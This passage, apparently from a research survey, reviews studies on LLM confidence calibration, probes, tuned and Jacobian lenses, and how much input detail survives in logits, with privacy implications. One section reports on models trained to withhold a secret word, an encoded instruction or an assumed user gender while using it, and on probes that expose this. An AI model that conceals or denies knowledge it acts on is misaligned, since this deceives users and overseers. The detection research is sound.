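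The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer. Switching prompts changed which method had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations. It also changed how well token probabilities separated right from wrong answers. Their average AUC rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence.

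The instructions in the prompt caused most of this change. Without instructions, the model may answer in a full sentence, so an answer can have a low probability at the start of the response even when the model would almost always give it. Telling the model to give only a short guess makes the wording much less uncertain. A fair comparison should therefore read the probability at the point where the answer appears in the response.

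#### Confidence in its own answers

P(True) avoids the wording problem because the model only has to judge the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared it with stated percentages in six open models. They presented each of the four options in an MMLU question as the model's own reply and asked how likely it was to be correct. In the usual chat format, P(True) had the lower calibration error in all six models, ranging from 0.11 to 0.65, compared with 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages.

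These errors are large partly because three of every four proposed answers were wrong. A model that answered "95 per cent" every time would have an error of 0.70, and several of the models did little better. When the researchers attributed the same answers to the user, stated confidence fell by an average of 18 percentage points and P(True) by 16. The models rated an answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared to be their own, and reading the logits didn't remove that bias.

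The calibration gap between stated confidence and token probabilities also depends on the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the two were about equally well calibrated on exam questions in English, but in African languages stated confidence had an error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities.

#### Giving the model a probe's confidence

Probes can be better calibrated than stated confidence, including for predictions about future events. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model and found a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model gave a probability of 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time. However, a probe is trained on examples with known outcomes, so some of its advantage may come from learning how often the model is right.

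A probe may also measure something different from what the model reports. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction associated with stated confidence. If so, a model's stated confidence isn't just a distorted version of the probe's estimate.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a way to make a probe's estimate available to people who can only read text. The probe scores the model's answers just before the model gives them, and the researchers train the model to state those scores as its confidence. In tests on factual questions with two families of open reasoning models, the method improved calibration, but neither the probe nor the trained model detected wrong answers that the model gives consistently. On a set of maths problems, the probe still ranked the answers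 well, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

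## Details a model was not asked about: what remains in the logits

A one-word answer to a yes/no question carries at most one bit of information, but the model computes it from thousands of activations. An Apple study, *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of the remaining detail survives in the logits. The logits of "Yes" and "No" revealed little beyond the answer, but a few dozen logits revealed properties of the input that the question hadn't mentioned.

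### One question about each object

The study used three models that accept images as well as text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6. The researchers used 2,400 computer-generated images, each showing three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colours, sizes and materials. For each of the 15,600 objects, they asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and told the model to reply in one word. They used the shortest description that picked out the object. It always named the shape, and in 84 per cent of cases it named at most one of colour, size and material.

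They then trained probes, in this case small neural networks, to predict the properties of the object in the question and of the objects in the background. All the probes used data from the point where the model produces its answer. Some received the activations of one layer, some the highest logits, and some the predictions of "yes" and "no" from every layer. The researchers tested the probes on images not used in training.

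### The tuned lens

The layer-by-layer predictions came from the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues developed as an improvement on the logit lens (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). The logit lens applies the model's final projection directly to an inner layer, which can fail because layers may represent the same thing in different ways. In two of the models tested, the logit lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had last read.

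The tuned lens first translates the activations h into the form that the final layer uses:

logits = W · norm(A h + b)

where W is the model's final projection and norm is its usual rescaling step. Each layer has its own A and b, and training adjusts them until the prediction is as close as possible to the model's final output. This training uses no labels such as colours or ages, so the lens can't learn those properties from labelled examples. Its predictions are much closer to the final output than the logit lens's.

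However, a lens trained to match the final output may skip the steps that lead there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports this criticism from the developers of a newer method, the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces that method, which measures how small changes at one layer affect what the model writes now and later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens then lists the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. Barez and colleagues note that these lists are hard to interpret in early layers and mostly show the upcoming output in the last layers.

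### From two logits to a few hundred

These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three models. The researchers set most of the logit counts to multiples of the number of layers, so these counts vary slightly between models.

| What the probe received | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's material | Object's size | Background colours | Background shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
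| Nothing (guessing) | 12 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Activations, best layer | 80 | 100 | 79 | 86 | 77 | 80 |
| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at every layer | 66 | 98 | 70 | 80 | 64 | 71 |
| 2 logits | 16 | 41 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| 10–13 logits (all forms of "yes" and "no") | 40 | 61 | 59 | 67 | 54 | 56 |
| 33–41 logits | 76 | 95 | 66 | 75 | 66 | 68 |
| 66–82 logits | 79 | 97 | 69 | 77 | 69 | 69 |
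| 165–205 logits | 78 | 78 | 63 | 77 | 60 | 60 |
| 495–615 logits | 14 | 42 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 |

The probes predicted the object's colour and shape almost as well from 66 to 82 logits as from the activations. Some background details were harder to recover from the logits. The probes predicted the sizes of the other objects with 67 per cent accuracy from the activations, but with at most 51 per cent from any set of logits.

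The tuned lens gave the probes two numbers per layer, also 66 to 82 in total. The final logits did about as well overall, and reading them doesn't require access to the model's inner layers.

Some questions mentioned the object's colour, material or size. When Fedzechkina and colleagues separated these cases, the probes predicted the mentioned properties more accurately, but they also predicted the unmentioned ones. They did better than chance using only the logits for forms of "yes" and "no", and reached what the researchers call high accuracy with about 17 to 20 logits.

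That is close to what an outsider might see, since a service may return only the 20 highest scores for each reply. But the probes always received the logits of the same tokens, while the top 20 tokens change from one image to the next. A probe using the top 20 would have to fill in missing scores, so those scores probably reveal less than the scores of 20 fixed tokens.

The researchers think the collapse in the last row may have happened because the probes overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the training data. The extra logits can't have removed information, because the largest set contains all the smaller ones. The percentages therefore show how much these particular probes learned, and a better probe might recover more. A revised version of the study, with linear probes, still concludes that moderately large sets of logits retain details irrelevant to the answer.

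#### Why more logits reveal more

Each logit is a weighted sum of the final activations, with different weights for each token:

x_k = w_k · h

Two logits give only two such sums. If a model is equally sure that it sees a red sphere in one image and a blue sphere in another, its "Yes" and "No" logits may be almost identical for both images. These logits mainly reflect things that affect the answer, such as image quality. When the researchers blurred the images or added noise, models often switched from "Yes" to "No". A probe could identify the type of distortion from the two logits 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by guessing.

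The weights for other tokens make their logits depend on other features of the activations. The object's colour might slightly raise the logit of one unlikely word and lower that of another without changing the logits of "Yes" or "No". Each added logit gives the probe another combination of the same activations.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show how many are enough to recover everything in the final activations. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token r from that of token k cancels the total in the softmax formula:

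log p_k − log p_r = (w_k − w_r) · h

If h contains D numbers, D of these differences are normally enough to determine it, and computing them takes D + 1 log-probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would mean using the log-probabilities of about 4,600 of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the weights can recover h only up to a fixed linear transformation, but a linear probe would work just as well on the transformed numbers.

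Almost all the loss of information therefore happens after the model computes its logits, when someone keeps only a few of them or picks one token. In principle, the final activations determine the whole input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost always produce different activations, and reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the output probabilities. Both arguments assume exact numbers, but computers round them.

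*Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that the text can also be recovered from the probabilities in practice, by training a model to reconstruct prompts. Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities of several successive tokens and, in their best comparison, raised the share of prompts recovered word for word from 17 to 60 per cent.

### Traces of the input and the model's answer

A probe can identify a metal sphere from the logits even though the highest logit is still "Yes". The probe has learned from thousands of labelled examples that metal objects tend to produce a certain pattern of scores, and the individual scores in that pattern may have nothing to do with metal. The prediction that the sphere is metal comes from the probe and is not an answer given by the model. *The First to Know* (2024) had already trained linear classifiers on vision-language models' first-token logits in this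 way.

To read the model's own answer, you would ask what the sphere is made of and compare the logits of "metal" and "rubber". That requires no training, but the model might answer "rubber" even if a probe could correctly detect metal from the logits of the original question.

Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that details in the top logits are ones the model treats as possibly relevant. But they also found that these details did not change the probability of "Yes" or "No". A simpler explanation for why the details survive is that each layer adds its result to the existing activations instead of replacing them, which tends to preserve information whether or not the model needs it.

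Garg's objection to the user probes applies here too, since an ordinary image classifier could identify the colours without the language model. But the objection matters less for privacy, because someone who receives the logits may not have the image.

### Models trained to withhold a fact

Logits can retain traces of an image given as input. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* tested whether a fact learned in training could also be recovered when the model wouldn't state it. The researchers trained some models to give hints about a secret word, others to follow an encoded instruction, and versions of Gemma-2-9B to treat every user as a woman or every user as a man. On questions where the user's gender mattered, the gender models did about as well as the original model did when told the gender, so they were using the fact that they denied having.

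A smaller language model then had to guess each secret. On ordinary questions, it usually did better when given words or concepts read from the first model's middle layers in addition to the question and reply. For the word and gender models, the same readings from the original model didn't help, so the useful information came from training on the secret.

When the questions asked for the secret directly, the models mostly refused or gave it away. Readings from the middle layers still helped with gender, but the best text-only methods did better, with success rates above 90 per cent for gender and the encoded instruction. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of the secret.

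The results for the secret word are consistent with this. On direct questions, Karvonen and colleagues' decoders found the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked for hints instead, and the same kind of decoder scored 80 per cent. The score may be higher because a model needs the word to give a hint, but they also accepted related words and read the activations at a different position.

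*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a system that describes activations in words and found signs of a secret word before the model had begun to reply. For one model, the descriptions named the secret at 21 per cent of the tokens in the user's message and 15 per cent of those in the reply. The word itself appeared in only 3 of the 384 conversations across the models tested.

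#### Reading the withheld gender

A simple linear method was enough to recover the gender. Balasubramanian and Feizi had a language model write contrasting sentences about gender, and used the difference between the sentences' average activations as a direction. They checked which way the secret training had moved the activations along that direction at words such as "I" in the user's message. This identified the trained-in gender 94 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. The decoder was right 91 per cent of the time, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled concepts, was right 72 per cent of the time.

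The sparse autoencoder did no better than guessing unless the researchers kept only the concepts related to gender. The linear method also relied on knowing that gender was the secret. These scores therefore measure how well the methods check for a suspected assumption, which is easier than discovering one that nobody has thought of.

The secrets may also have been unusually easy to read. In an early draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations, which made the readings from their activations unrealistically successful. The researchers added ten times as much ordinary chat data to correct this. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that the way such models are trained strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret them. A secret learned gradually over several stages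 of training might be harder to find.

These models made the same assumption about every user, so reading it reveals nothing about a particular person. This differs from inferring someone's gender from a conversation, and from hidden knowledge of facts, where a probe ranks answers better than the model's output does.

### Who could learn something about a user

Even if a model refuses to discuss a user's gender or health, its activations or logits may therefore still contain that information. This is a privacy risk when someone can see them without being entitled to see the input. For example, a company might delete a conversation but keep the logits on file, or share them with a partner that was supposed to receive only the answer. A user who uploads a photo and gets back the logits learns nothing new, because they already have the photo.

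Stored activations are a greater risk. Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from them, so a conversation may still be recoverable if its text is deleted but its activations are kept.

Fedzechkina and colleagues warn that outsiders could also recover the information in the logits by asking the same question many times. This would be slow when the model is confident, because the useful details may be spread over many tokens that almost never appear in a reply. Outsiders would also need repeated access to the model with the private image. Access to the logits is therefore a more practical concern.

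The study also didn't test personal information. It treats colours and shapes as stand-ins for attributes such as race, gender and location, and leaves those for later work. A background object is probably the closest comparison to an incidental detail in a user's photo, and the best accuracy from the logits for background colours and shapes was 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is too unreliable for a firm conclusion about one person, but it could reveal something about a large group of users.

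A company that needs only a measure of confidence can reduce the risk by sharing fewer logits. The probes given only the "Yes" and "No" logits identified the object's colour 16 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent by guessing, and recovered essentially nothing about the background.
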